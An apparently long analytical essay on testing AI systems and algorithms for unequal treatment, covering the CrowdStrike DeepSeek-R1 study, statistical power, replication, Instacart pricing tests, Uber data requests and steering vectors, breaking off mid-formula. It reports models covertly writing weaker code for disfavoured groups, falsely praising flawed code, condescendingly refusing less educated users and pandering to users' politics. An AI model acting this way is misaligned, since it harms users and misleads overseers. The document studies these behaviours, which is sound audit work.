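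CrowdStrike sent each of 50 tasks five times in each of 121 configurations, for a total of 50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 requests. Its list of phrases is consistent with 121 configurations if "none" counts as one of the twelve general descriptions and one of the nine places or groups. Combining the descriptions with the places or groups gives 12 × 9 = 108 configurations, and the thirteen named organisations, each used alone, bring the total to 121. One configuration is then the plain prompt, which leaves 120 to compare with it.

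A second AI model graded the code for security. CrowdStrike had a person grade 85 of the answers, and the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though these figures give 43%. It also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet in general. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted.

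CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things. The insecure code would then be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in other areas.

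CrowdStrike compared the Tibetan industrial control system with a prompt that mentioned no customer, so part of the increase may come from the words "industrial control system". It could easily fix this by publishing the rate for an industrial control system in the United States, which is a better placebo and is also covered by its list. CrowdStrike also doesn't explain how it counted refusals. If it left them out, the Falun Gong results may rest on an easier or harder set of tasks than the baseline.

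In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". Uren pointed out that the company gave a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the rest of Tibet. Uren assumed that those rates were less bad. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds to the doubt by reporting that CrowdStrike found nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State, while CrowdStrike's own article gives a maximum increase of 50%. The two figures may come from different tests or measures, but readers cannot check this without the full results.

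### Whether chance could explain the gap

The standard check is the two-proportion test. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in two arms of an experiment, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and p̄ is the failure rate in both arms combined, then

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Each of CrowdStrike's arms had 50 × 5 = 250 runs. The published rate of 27.2% fits this, since it is exactly 68 out of 250. The combined rate is 0.231, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.0377, and z = 0.082 / 0.0377 ≈ 2.2. A gap that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

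For a single planned comparison, p = 0.03 would count as significant. But CrowdStrike could make 120 comparisons with the plain prompt. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, we would expect three or four results that extreme, about half of them in the direction of worse code. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons, lowering it to about 0.0004. The Tibetan system's p-value is far above that limit, and its failure rate would have had to be about 33% to pass.

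The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Wang and colleagues applied to 63 comparisons, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a researcher declares significant. Under it, a p-value of 0.03 could count as significant only if at least 72 of the 120 comparisons had p-values about as low or lower.

CrowdStrike may well have stronger evidence in the data it did not publish. It says political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, so it had some idea what to look for. Each place or group also appears in 3,000 runs across twelve configurations. If CrowdStrike compared all the Tibet runs with all the runs that named no place, a gap of three percentage points would still be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight such comparisons, provided the runs were independent. The company says several phrases had statistically significant effects,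 but gives neither the test it used nor the counts.

A tester can calculate beforehand how many runs she needs. For equal arms, the usual formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of runs in each arm, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of the stated size. For rates of 19% and 27.2%, the formula gives about 410 runs per arm. With 250 runs per arm, the power was about 59%.

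| True gap, from a 19% baseline | Runs per arm for one planned comparison | Runs per arm with a Bonferroni correction for 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 points | 410 | 1,000 |
| 4.1 points | 1,550 | 3,770 |
| 2 points | 6,280 | 15,270 |

The smaller gaps matter because luck usually inflates the most striking of many results. Anyone trying to confirm the Tibet finding should design the test to detect a gap smaller than 8.2 points and use new runs, since the old ones prompted the hypothesis.

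### Why repeats of one task are not independent

The calculation treats the 250 runs in an arm as 250 separate pieces of evidence, but they come from only 50 tasks. The Tibet arm had about 20 more vulnerable answers than the baseline. In the extreme case, all 20 could come from four tasks that the model always solved securely without the phrase and always insecurely with it. The two-proportion test would still give p of about 0.03. A test that counts tasks instead would be based on only four changes, all in the same direction, and would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

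*AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) uses a standard formula to account for similarity among runs in the same cluster. The design effect is 1 + (n − 1) × ICC, where n is the number of runs in each cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those runs are. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. If each coding task were run five times and the ICC were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and 250 runs would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones. Scherr's 1,320 simulated conversations about 11 health topics were equivalent to between 29 and 163 independent conversations, depending on the outcome.

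That formula can be too pessimistic for matched requests. Both arms contain the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out if the tester compares the arms task by task. Variation in the cue's effect does not cancel out. The cue may, for example, ruin database code but leave encryption code unaffected. The tester can handle this by calculating one difference for each task and analysing those 50 differences. If she has money for more runs, she will usually learn more from new tasks than from repeating the old ones.

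### A failed replication

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes an effort to reproduce the CrowdStrike result. The researchers used two of the political triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference. Nor did they find one with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, or on 282 samples from a security benchmark that checks code with conventional software instead of an AI judge. In a separate test of general coding ability, the model solved problems normally and began to refuse only when the prompt described the customer as a Falun Gong terrorist group.

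This weakens CrowdStrike's claim less than it may seem to. With 100 runs per arm, a test has only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, even if the runs are independent. The researchers' first AI judge also rated about 85% of the ordinary code vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. One commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was that insecure. The two teams may have set tasks of different difficulty or defined "vulnerable" differently. The researchers warned that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details they might have needed.

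So the Tibet effect remains unconfirmed. To settle the question, somebody would have to rerun CrowdStrike's tasks with its grading instructions, a suitable placebo and at least 1,000 runs per arm.

### From stated identities to styles of writing

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions, adding a short user biography before each question. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users described as having little education and for those described as non-native English speakers. The pattern was weaker on the science questions, where GPT-4's losses were not statistically significant.

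Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when no user biography was given. Of its refusals to less educated users, 43.74% contained condescending or mocking language. It told one of them that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude could answer some of these questions correctly for other people, so the refusals disadvantaged these users and were not just a difference in style. Jad Kabbara suggested to MIT News that training may encourage models to withhold information from users they might mislead.

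MIT publicised the results in February 2026, but the models tested were from 2023 and 2024. The biographies were also mostly AI-generated caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way.

In September 2026, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) reported a more realistic test, based on real requests for help with writing, many of them in Chinese. A model translated the Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, and the researchers gave 5,000 versions to 34 open models. Answer quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five for each one-point improvement on a four-point fluency scale, depending on the aspect of fluency. The models reproduced weak organisation and vocabulary in their answers, but not spelling mistakes.

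These effects are small, though they could add up for someone who scores low on several aspects at once. They could also partly reflect the requests themselves, because some less fluent versions may have been less clear about what the user wanted. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.55. For the immigrants in the tax example, the study supports a link between non-native writing and worse answers, but it doesn't show how much better a model could have done with the same unclear question.

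In Haq and Saldías's experiment, all the refusals came from Gemma and none from Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, so a result for one model is poor evidence about another.

### Politics, health and subscription tiers

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested whether chatbots tailor political information to their users. They had a DeepSeek model play users with five political outlooks and three tones of voice. These simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, but never stated their ideology. The researchers ran each combination 100 times with fixed instructions.

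*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The conversations were only loosely matched, because the simulated users argued for their opinions and each reply affected what they wrote next. A chatbot that agrees with a conservative argument in one chat and a progressive one in another may be reacting to the arguments rather than the person.

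The result about identical facts is more persuasive. If a chatbot tells one user that a claim about vaccines is certain and another that it is doubtful, at least one of them has the wrong impression. But the users may not feel disadvantaged, and some would prefer the answer they got. Fortune (2025) quotes an MIT study of election answers that describes a trade-off between being responsive to users and staying neutral.

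Health raises a similar difficulty, because treating people differently can be good care. A suicidal user and a mildly stressed one should not get the same reply, so a tester has to measure whether each user got a safe answer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, in simulated conversations about mental health. The amount of concerning behaviour depended on the user's profile, more so for some chatbots than others. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

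Scherr compared models from different ChatGPT tiers. GPT-4o, which free users had until February 2026, averaged 227 words per answer. GPT-5.2-chat, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, averaged 305, and the paid GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 423. The paid model's answers were more readable than GPT-4o's but colder in tone, and an automatic classifier gave them the highest scores for bias.

The bias finding is weak. Model choice explained no more than about 4% of the variation in the bias scores, and the six supposedly separate kinds of bias were almost perfectly correlated, so the classifier may have measured only one thing. The study is more useful as a warning against assuming that paying customers get better service on every measure. It doesn't show covert treatment, because OpenAI tells customers they are paying for a different model. A tester looking for an undisclosed gap would have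 to select the same named model on free and paid accounts and send both the same questions.

### The app and the API

Scherr sent all the requests through OpenAI's API, which is convenient but may not reproduce what people see in the app. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues compared API and app answers from seven systems on nine benchmarks. The API answers were more accurate for all seven systems, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The largest gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 19 points, on a test of common-sense reasoning.

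They could not determine the cause. Adding publicly circulating versions of the apps' system prompts barely reduced the accuracy gap, and changing the sampling and reasoning settings did not reliably close it. The companies may have served slightly different models under the same name. Still, app users are a class of users too, and on these tests the app gave somewhat worse answers than the API from what appeared to be the same model.

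*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found large differences between the app and API versions of an OpenAI model when simulated users expressed delusions. OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations in the app to a reasoning model, and testers cannot examine that router at scale through the API. Someone who suspects discrimination in an app therefore has to test the app itself, which is slower. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and they warn that a platform's terms of service may forbid automated use even for research.

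CrowdStrike instead ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights itself. Its results can't show what users of DeepSeek's app received, but any real effect of the word "Tibet" in that experiment had to come from the model rather than from a router, an account flag or a filter.

### Searching for a rare trigger

All these testers knew which cue they wanted to study. A tester who doesn't know which cue to look for can need a very large number of requests. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 would affect 0.03% of traffic. If a tester sends n random requests and each has that chance of triggering an intervention, the probability of triggering at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests.

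If the system normally fails 10% of the time and the intervention makes failure certain, those 10,000 requests would contain about three weakened answers among perhaps a thousand ordinary mistakes, and she would probably not notice them. The intervention would raise the average failure rate by 0.027 percentage points. By the sample-size formula, detecting that would take about 19 million requests per arm.

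A tester who knows the trigger needs far fewer requests. If a classifier catches nine in ten requests on a certain subject, two requests give her a 99% chance of triggering it at least once. If the intervention then raises the failure rate from 10% to 40%, about 30 runs in each group will usually reveal the difference. Changing the subject can also change the difficulty, which would make the comparison unfair. One solution is to ask for the same data-processing program twice, once for training a language model and once for forecasting the weather.

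A targeted test can need only a few pairs of requests. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) compares requests at the reasoning level the customer bought with matched control requests at another level. At one reseller the paid requests scored 0.94 and the controls 0.06, and six pairs were enough to certify the service. If a reseller treated both requests alike, and each pair were equally likely to favour either one, the paid request would score higher in all six pairs only once in 64 attempts. At another reseller both scored about 0.07, so customers were not getting the reasoning they had paid for. Response time was not a reliable sign of honest service, because some services that failed certification took longer to answer than an honest one.

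Software can also choose the most informative requests. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for systems that score or rank things, such as hate-speech filters. The software trains two small stand-in models that approximately match the answers collected so far, one with the largest gap between two groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. It then queries the real system about the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the largest and smallest gaps are close together.

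On a filter that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the difference on GPT-4.1-mini was much smaller, at 148 queries against 212. The tester must start with a pool of cases whose correct answers and groups she already knows. The method can measure a gap between known groups with fewer queries, but it won't uncover a trigger that is absent from the pool.

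A tester who doesn't know the trigger can screen many candidates with a small test of each, then retest the ones that seem to have an effect. If she tries 1,000 phrases and none has any effect, about 50 will still appear to have one at the 0.05 level. A second round with new requests would reduce those to two or three, and a third would probably eliminate them. Leaks, complaints and system cards help here by shortening the list of candidates.

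### Which elements a matched test can prove

A well-run test is strong evidence of a difference in treatment. The tester decides who uses the phone app, which avoids the problem of the immigrants who all used it. Whether the difference is a disadvantage depends on what the score measures.

The experiment proves that the cue changes the answer, but the tester must also show that members of the class give off that cue. If the cue is a stated identity, the connection is obvious, but few people may type it. If the cue is a writing style, she needs evidence of how the class writes, and perhaps tests by real customers. A test that finds no disadvantage would prove little if the company recognised the test accounts and treated them better than others.

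To test for concealment, the tester can check the transcripts for any notice that an answer was weaker. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1's answer contained flawed payment code and a claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". But models often generate praise for their own bad work, so this claim is not evidence that anyone designed a cover-up. The tester must also check whether the company disclosed the practice elsewhere.

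Matched requests mostly can't prove intent. A narrow pattern can suggest it, for example if quality falls for one competitor's staff and for nobody at similar firms. Even then, the competitor's name may have acquired bad associations in training, as CrowdStrike suspects happened with "Falun Gong". If the tester sends the company the results and it leaves the gap in place, it can no longer say that it was unaware, although under *Feeney* that knowledge would still not amount to intent.

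## Comparing what real users receive

The accounts in a matched test are usually new and empty. A real customer's account holds months of chats or purchases, a home address, a subscription tier and perhaps a flag from a fraud filter. If the company's software uses any of these to decide what a customer gets, a tester with new accounts may find nothing wrong. The tax chatbot, for example, might give immigrants poor answers only after it has stored several conversations in simple English. A tester who switches memory off to make the comparison fair would never see this.

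Comparisons of real accounts are weaker in one respect, because a tester can't randomly choose which users are immigrants the way she can randomly assign cues to invented accounts. Real immigrants may differ from other customers in their phones, neighbourhoods and questions, and any of these differences could cause a gap in what the two groups receive.

Researchers use three main designs. In a synchronised test, volunteers make the same request from their own accounts at the same moment, so neither the question nor the time can explain a difference. In a data donation, volunteers hand over a record of what they have received. New York University's Ad Observatory, for example, gave people a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Donations capture ordinary use, but two people rarely ask a chatbot the same thing, so researchers have to find comparable cases afterwards.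 In a personal-data request, volunteers use privacy law to obtain the company's records about them, which can include information the company never showed them.

### The Instacart experiments

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a synchronised test of Instacart, a US app for ordering groceries from local shops. Groundwork, an economic think tank, ran the study with Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union. Instacart bought Eversight, whose AI software lets shops and brands experiment with prices, in 2022.

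In five experiments in September 2025, 437 volunteers collected prices from three Safeway and two Target stores. The volunteers in each experiment selected the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts at the same time, took screenshots and left without buying. Four experiments took place by video call. In the fifth, the volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington and still saw different prices, so the location of their phones can't be the whole explanation.

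Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. The highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One Safeway in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

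This is good evidence of a difference, but the size of the disadvantage is less certain. The researchers estimate that the variation could cost a family of four $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it always got the highest total instead of the lowest. If the software kept switching the family between higher and lower prices at random, the gains and losses would partly cancel out, and an hour-long test can't show whether that happened.

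The screenshots also can't show what Safeway would have charged without the experiment, so it is unclear which price counts as normal. Instacart said most customers see the standard price. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a set of slides by two members of the team, responds that 92% of shoppers would have paid more than the lowest total, a figure from the Seattle store. Both statements could be true. At that store, 62% of volunteers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the standard price, the experiment gave the other 38% a discount and overcharged nobody. If the standard price was $3.99, the experiment overcharged 92%.

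Some differences did not affect what customers paid. Everyone at one Washington store saw Heinz ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. This would have given customers different impressions of how much they had saved, which could support a deception claim.

### Random groups or personal prices

Instacart told the researchers that the price tests were short and randomised, used no personal or demographic data, and were run by only ten retail partners. It also said that retailers set their own prices. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be, which means that Instacart itself had set the prices for Target's groceries.

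Gardner and Gedye note that patents held by Instacart and Eversight mention customers' age, gender, household size and income. Instacart said the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". That is plausible, since companies often patent methods they never use, so a patent alone doesn't show what a company did. Instacart also conceded that brands may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount, which is more useful evidence. The researchers recorded prices after discounts, so their data might not distinguish a targeted discount from a random price test.

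The volunteers also fell into groups whose members saw the same price for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, seven such groups included nearly everyone. If software had picked each item's price separately at random, two people would almost never have matched on a whole basket, so a single assignment must have set many prices at once. But a company could make that assignment at random or based on customer profiles, and the groups would look the same either way.

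The researchers asked volunteers about their age, race, gender and income to find out whether prices differed by class of user. They compared average prices between groups, then used regression models to consider several traits together. The differences were small and not statistically significant. Experience with Instacart did not predict prices either, though the team had not collected shopping histories in the Safeway tests.

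The study therefore proves that customers got different prices, but it doesn't link the difference to a class. It also supports concealment in the weak sense, because Instacart knew that customers were unaware of the experiment. However, it said so publicly, on a web page that told retailers, "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

### How large a gap the study could have missed

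Finding no link is informative only if the study could have detected one. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions, which left 193 of the 437. Rearranging the sample-size formula for averages gives the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting:

d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and d is measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly the typical distance of a price from the average. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, the published totals imply a standard deviation of about 2.5% of an $86 basket. If the other stores were similar, and the researchers could pool all five experiments, the limits would be:

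| Volunteers analysed | Sizes of the two groups | Detectable gap, in standard deviations | Gap as a share of the basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | 96 and 97 | 0.40 | 1.0% |
| 193 | 19 and 174 | 0.68 | 1.7% |
| 437 | 218 and 219 | 0.27 | 0.7% |
| 437 | 44 and 393 | 0.45 | 1.1% |

So the study would probably have detected a gap if, for example, women had paid 2% more than men. It could easily have missed a gap of 0.5%, or a somewhat larger one that affected a small minority. Even a 1% gap would cost Instacart's typical family about $170 a year. The smallest detectable gaps are also larger than these limits suggest, because a researcher who tests several traits has to correct for the number of comparisons.

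A better study would recruit enough people from each class in advance and ask about traits that pricing software is likely to use. According to Instacart's documentation, brands can target offers by whether a customer is new and how close they live to a competing store. The study would also need more stores. In each experiment, all the volunteers selected the same store, so a rule that raised prices in certain neighbourhoods would have affected them equally. Neighbourhood can be a proxy for race, so this is a serious omission in a test for discrimination.

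Repeating the experiment with the same people would also help distinguish profiling from random price tests. Separate random tests should reassign the volunteers to prices each time, whereas a profile would tend to give the same people high prices again. Repetition alone wouldn't be enough, because software can also assign an account to a random group once and keep it there for months. Each volunteer could therefore open a second account, with no history, in the same session. If one class's old accounts consistently got higher prices than their new ones, and other people's did not, the likely cause would be something in the account history.

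### What happened after the study

The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025. Eight days later Reuters reported that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information, about Eversight. The FTC would not confirm an investigation but said it was "disturbed" by press accounts of the pricing, according to The Star's *FTC probes Instacart's AI pricing tool, source says; shares drop* (2025).

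Instacart announced on 22 December that it was ending all item price tests on its platform immediately. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts there. Targeted offers therefore remain possible.

In January 2026 New York's Attorney General asked Instacart how it had chosen which customers to include in the experiments, as Godoy (2026) reported. The volunteers could not answer that question from their screenshots. New York law requires a clear notice when a company uses personal data to set a price, and the Attorney General objected that Instacart had put its notice on a page reachable only through fine print. Instacart said it complied fully.

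The FTC has published no finding about the experiments from its investigation. The legal notes in Instacart's quarterly report to June 2026 describe a $60 million FTC settlement, but the settlement concerned delivery advertising and subscriptions. On 28 October the FTC opened a wider study of personalised prices and pay. It ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set these prices and pay. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that the orders are not a finding that anyone broke the law. The companies have 45 days to reply, so their answers are due around mid-December.

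The FTC has also proposed a policy that makes the dispute over randomness legally important. According to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), the policy says that failing to disclose clearly that a price depends on personal data may be unfair or deceptive if consumers reasonably expect that it doesn't. One of the FTC's examples, described by the law firm Willkie (2026), is a food-delivery company that charges more when its data suggest that a customer can't easily leave home. A purely random experiment uses no personal data, so it would seem to fall outside the policy, even if customers dislike it just as much.

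### What Uber drivers' records revealed

Screenshots show only what a company chooses to display, but personal-data requests can reveal more. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. The non-profit requested records from Uber on behalf of 258 UK drivers, who had together made more than 1.5 million trips since 2016.

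Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. It stopped showing drivers the fare and barred them from asking passengers about it, so drivers could no longer work out Uber's share of a trip. But Uber's replies to the data requests still contained the fares. Each reply had 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by their timestamps.

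After the change, Uber's mean share remained 25%, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Uber's income for each hour a driver spent on trips, after paying the driver, rose 38% to £11.70. Uber took a larger share of expensive fares, which helps explain how this income rose while its mean share stayed the same. Drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation.

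The records show how Uber divided individual fares, which drivers could not have discovered from the app. They are weaker evidence of why hourly pay fell, as the researchers acknowledge, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing. Of the 114 drivers with records for a full year both before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The paper plots the two groups separately and shows their pay diverging after 2023, but sorting drivers by whether their pay later rose or fell would produce a divergence even if every change were due to luck.

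The study also did not find a class of drivers whom the algorithm disfavoured. The winners and losers had similar hours and experience, though the winners accepted a somewhat larger share of the trips Uber offered them. The study could hardly have compared men with women, because 96% of the sample was male.

The company also decides what its records contain, and it can change them. For a year from February 2022, the field for the passenger's fare contained something else, so the researchers had to exclude that period from their analysis of Uber's share. Similar changes may affect another of their findings. They argue that dynamic pricing made drivers' experience less useful, because statistical models trained on earlier trips could not predict pay in 2023. In their results, models trained on any single year from 2018 to 2022 failed badly, but models trained on 2016 or 2017 predicted 2023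 pay fairly well. Changes in the records might explain that pattern, which a change in Uber's pay formula alone would not obviously produce.

### The rights behind a data request

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the UK has kept the same right. A company normally has one month to reply and can't charge for the first copy. Article 20 adds a right to receive some of the data in a machine-readable form. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dental patient did not have to give a reason for requesting his records, even though he wanted evidence for a possible claim against the dentist.

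If a user of the tax chatbot requests her data, the company's reply might include her past conversations, subscription tier, account flags and the experiments the company enrolled her in. Because the reply won't include other people's data, she can't tell whether a flag on her account is more common among immigrants. To find out, many users would have to request their data and pool the replies.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different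 might be. This is close to asking the company to run a matched test on its own system. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

The right to an explanation mainly concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A rejected loan or job application qualifies, but one poor chatbot answer probably doesn't. Even the basic right of access can be hard to use. Binns and colleagues say getting a reply often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how regulators interpreted "abuse", that could obstruct research like the Uber study. The United States has no general federal equivalent, though California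 lets residents obtain their data, including inferences a company has drawn about them.

### Who volunteers

Volunteers differ from other users, which matters more for some claims than for others. If two volunteers see different prices for the same eggs, the difference is real however the researchers recruited them. But the share of all customers who see the higher price may not match the share among volunteers. Groundwork recruited many of its volunteers from active Consumer Reports members, and everyone had to use the Instacart app and take a series of screenshots during a video call. People who struggled with this were more likely to be missing from the results, so the study may provide little evidence about customers with poor digital skills.

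The problem is worse when people join because they suspect bad treatment. If immigrants volunteer for a study of the tax chatbot after getting wrong answers, while others volunteer out of curiosity, the donated chats will show a gap even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. Binns and colleagues removed stable differences between drivers by comparing the same drivers before and after dynamic pricing. But they used only data that Uber supplied from October 2023 onwards, when drivers already knew how the change had affected them. Drivers whose pay had fallen may have been keener to take part, so the figure of 93 out of 114 may overstate the proportion of all drivers who lost pay.

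The researchers compared their sample with official figures for London's private-hire drivers and found a similar proportion of men but fewer older drivers. Such checks are useful, but they can't detect whether participants differ from other drivers in motive. It is better to invite a random sample of users, pay them, and describe the study in neutral terms until they have supplied their data. Asking all of them to send the same requests also prevents people from donating only their worst experiences.

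### Legal risks for testers

Many terms of service forbid automated access, false identities or copying content. A company that detects a breach can close the account, which may end the study. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind the Ad Observatory, citing its privacy obligations under an FTC order. An FTC official replied that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

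In the United States, testers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious accounts to test hiring sites for race and sex discrimination. A federal judge held that breaching a site's terms would not in itself be a crime under the Act. The following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding that a police officer entitled to use a database did not violate the Act by searching it for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

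In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It added that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not in itself justify federal charges. That somewhat reassures people testing for discrimination, who may not count as security researchers. But the department can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court thought that copying public profiles probably did not violate the Act, but a trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 without a public-interest defence.

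Volunteers who use their own accounts and take their own screenshots run much less risk than a researcher who operates hundreds of fake accounts. But researchers who collect volunteers' data have a duty to protect it, because chat histories and travel records are sensitive and may mention people who never agreed to take part. Before analysing the Uber data, Binns and colleagues obtained ethical approval, completed a data-protection assessment, removed names and email addresses, and replaced each driver's identifier with a code that they could not trace back to the driver.

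## Examining the model from the inside

An outside tester may find that the tax chatbot gives immigrants worse answers, but she has to guess which part of the system is responsible. If she has the model's weights, she can run the model herself, record its internal activity while it reads a request, and alter that activity to see whether the answer changes. Anyone can run such a white-box test on an open model like DeepSeek-R1, but testing a closed model requires the company's consent or a regulator with the power to demand access.

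### Concepts as directions

A language model converts a request into lists of several thousand numbers and updates them through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer, called a hidden state, is the model's internal representation of the text so far. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list, and no single number stands for gender or race.

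A researcher can find a direction for gender by running the model on descriptions of women and of men, averaging the hidden states for each set, and subtracting the men's average from the women's. Adding the resulting steering vector to the hidden state strengthens the concept "female" inside the model without changing the prompt, and subtracting it weakens the concept. Companies can use steering vectors too. Anthropic named them among the possible methods for its hidden limit on Claude Fable 5.

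A researcher can also use a direction as a probe, which reads a concept from the hidden state without changing it. High probe scores can be misleading. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2024 study whose probes read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activity of a Llama model, with scores between 0.91 and 0.98. The 2024 study presented these scores as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. But a simple classifier that saw only the wording of the conversations did almost as well. The probes may therefore have detected little more than vocabulary, so their scores can't establish that the model has such a picture, although it may.

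A good probe also does not show an auditor how to change the model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two methods in three models. Steering favoured different directions from probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

### Steering four simulated decisions

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) simulated criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis, using cases where gender or race should make no difference. In the trials, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, either in African American Language or in the English that most white Americans speak. The credit task used 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset. The models were small open ones from 2024, including versions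 specialised in law, finance and medicine.

The researchers first removed or neutralised explicit mentions of gender or race in the prompt. At one layer of the model, they then replaced the hidden state h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

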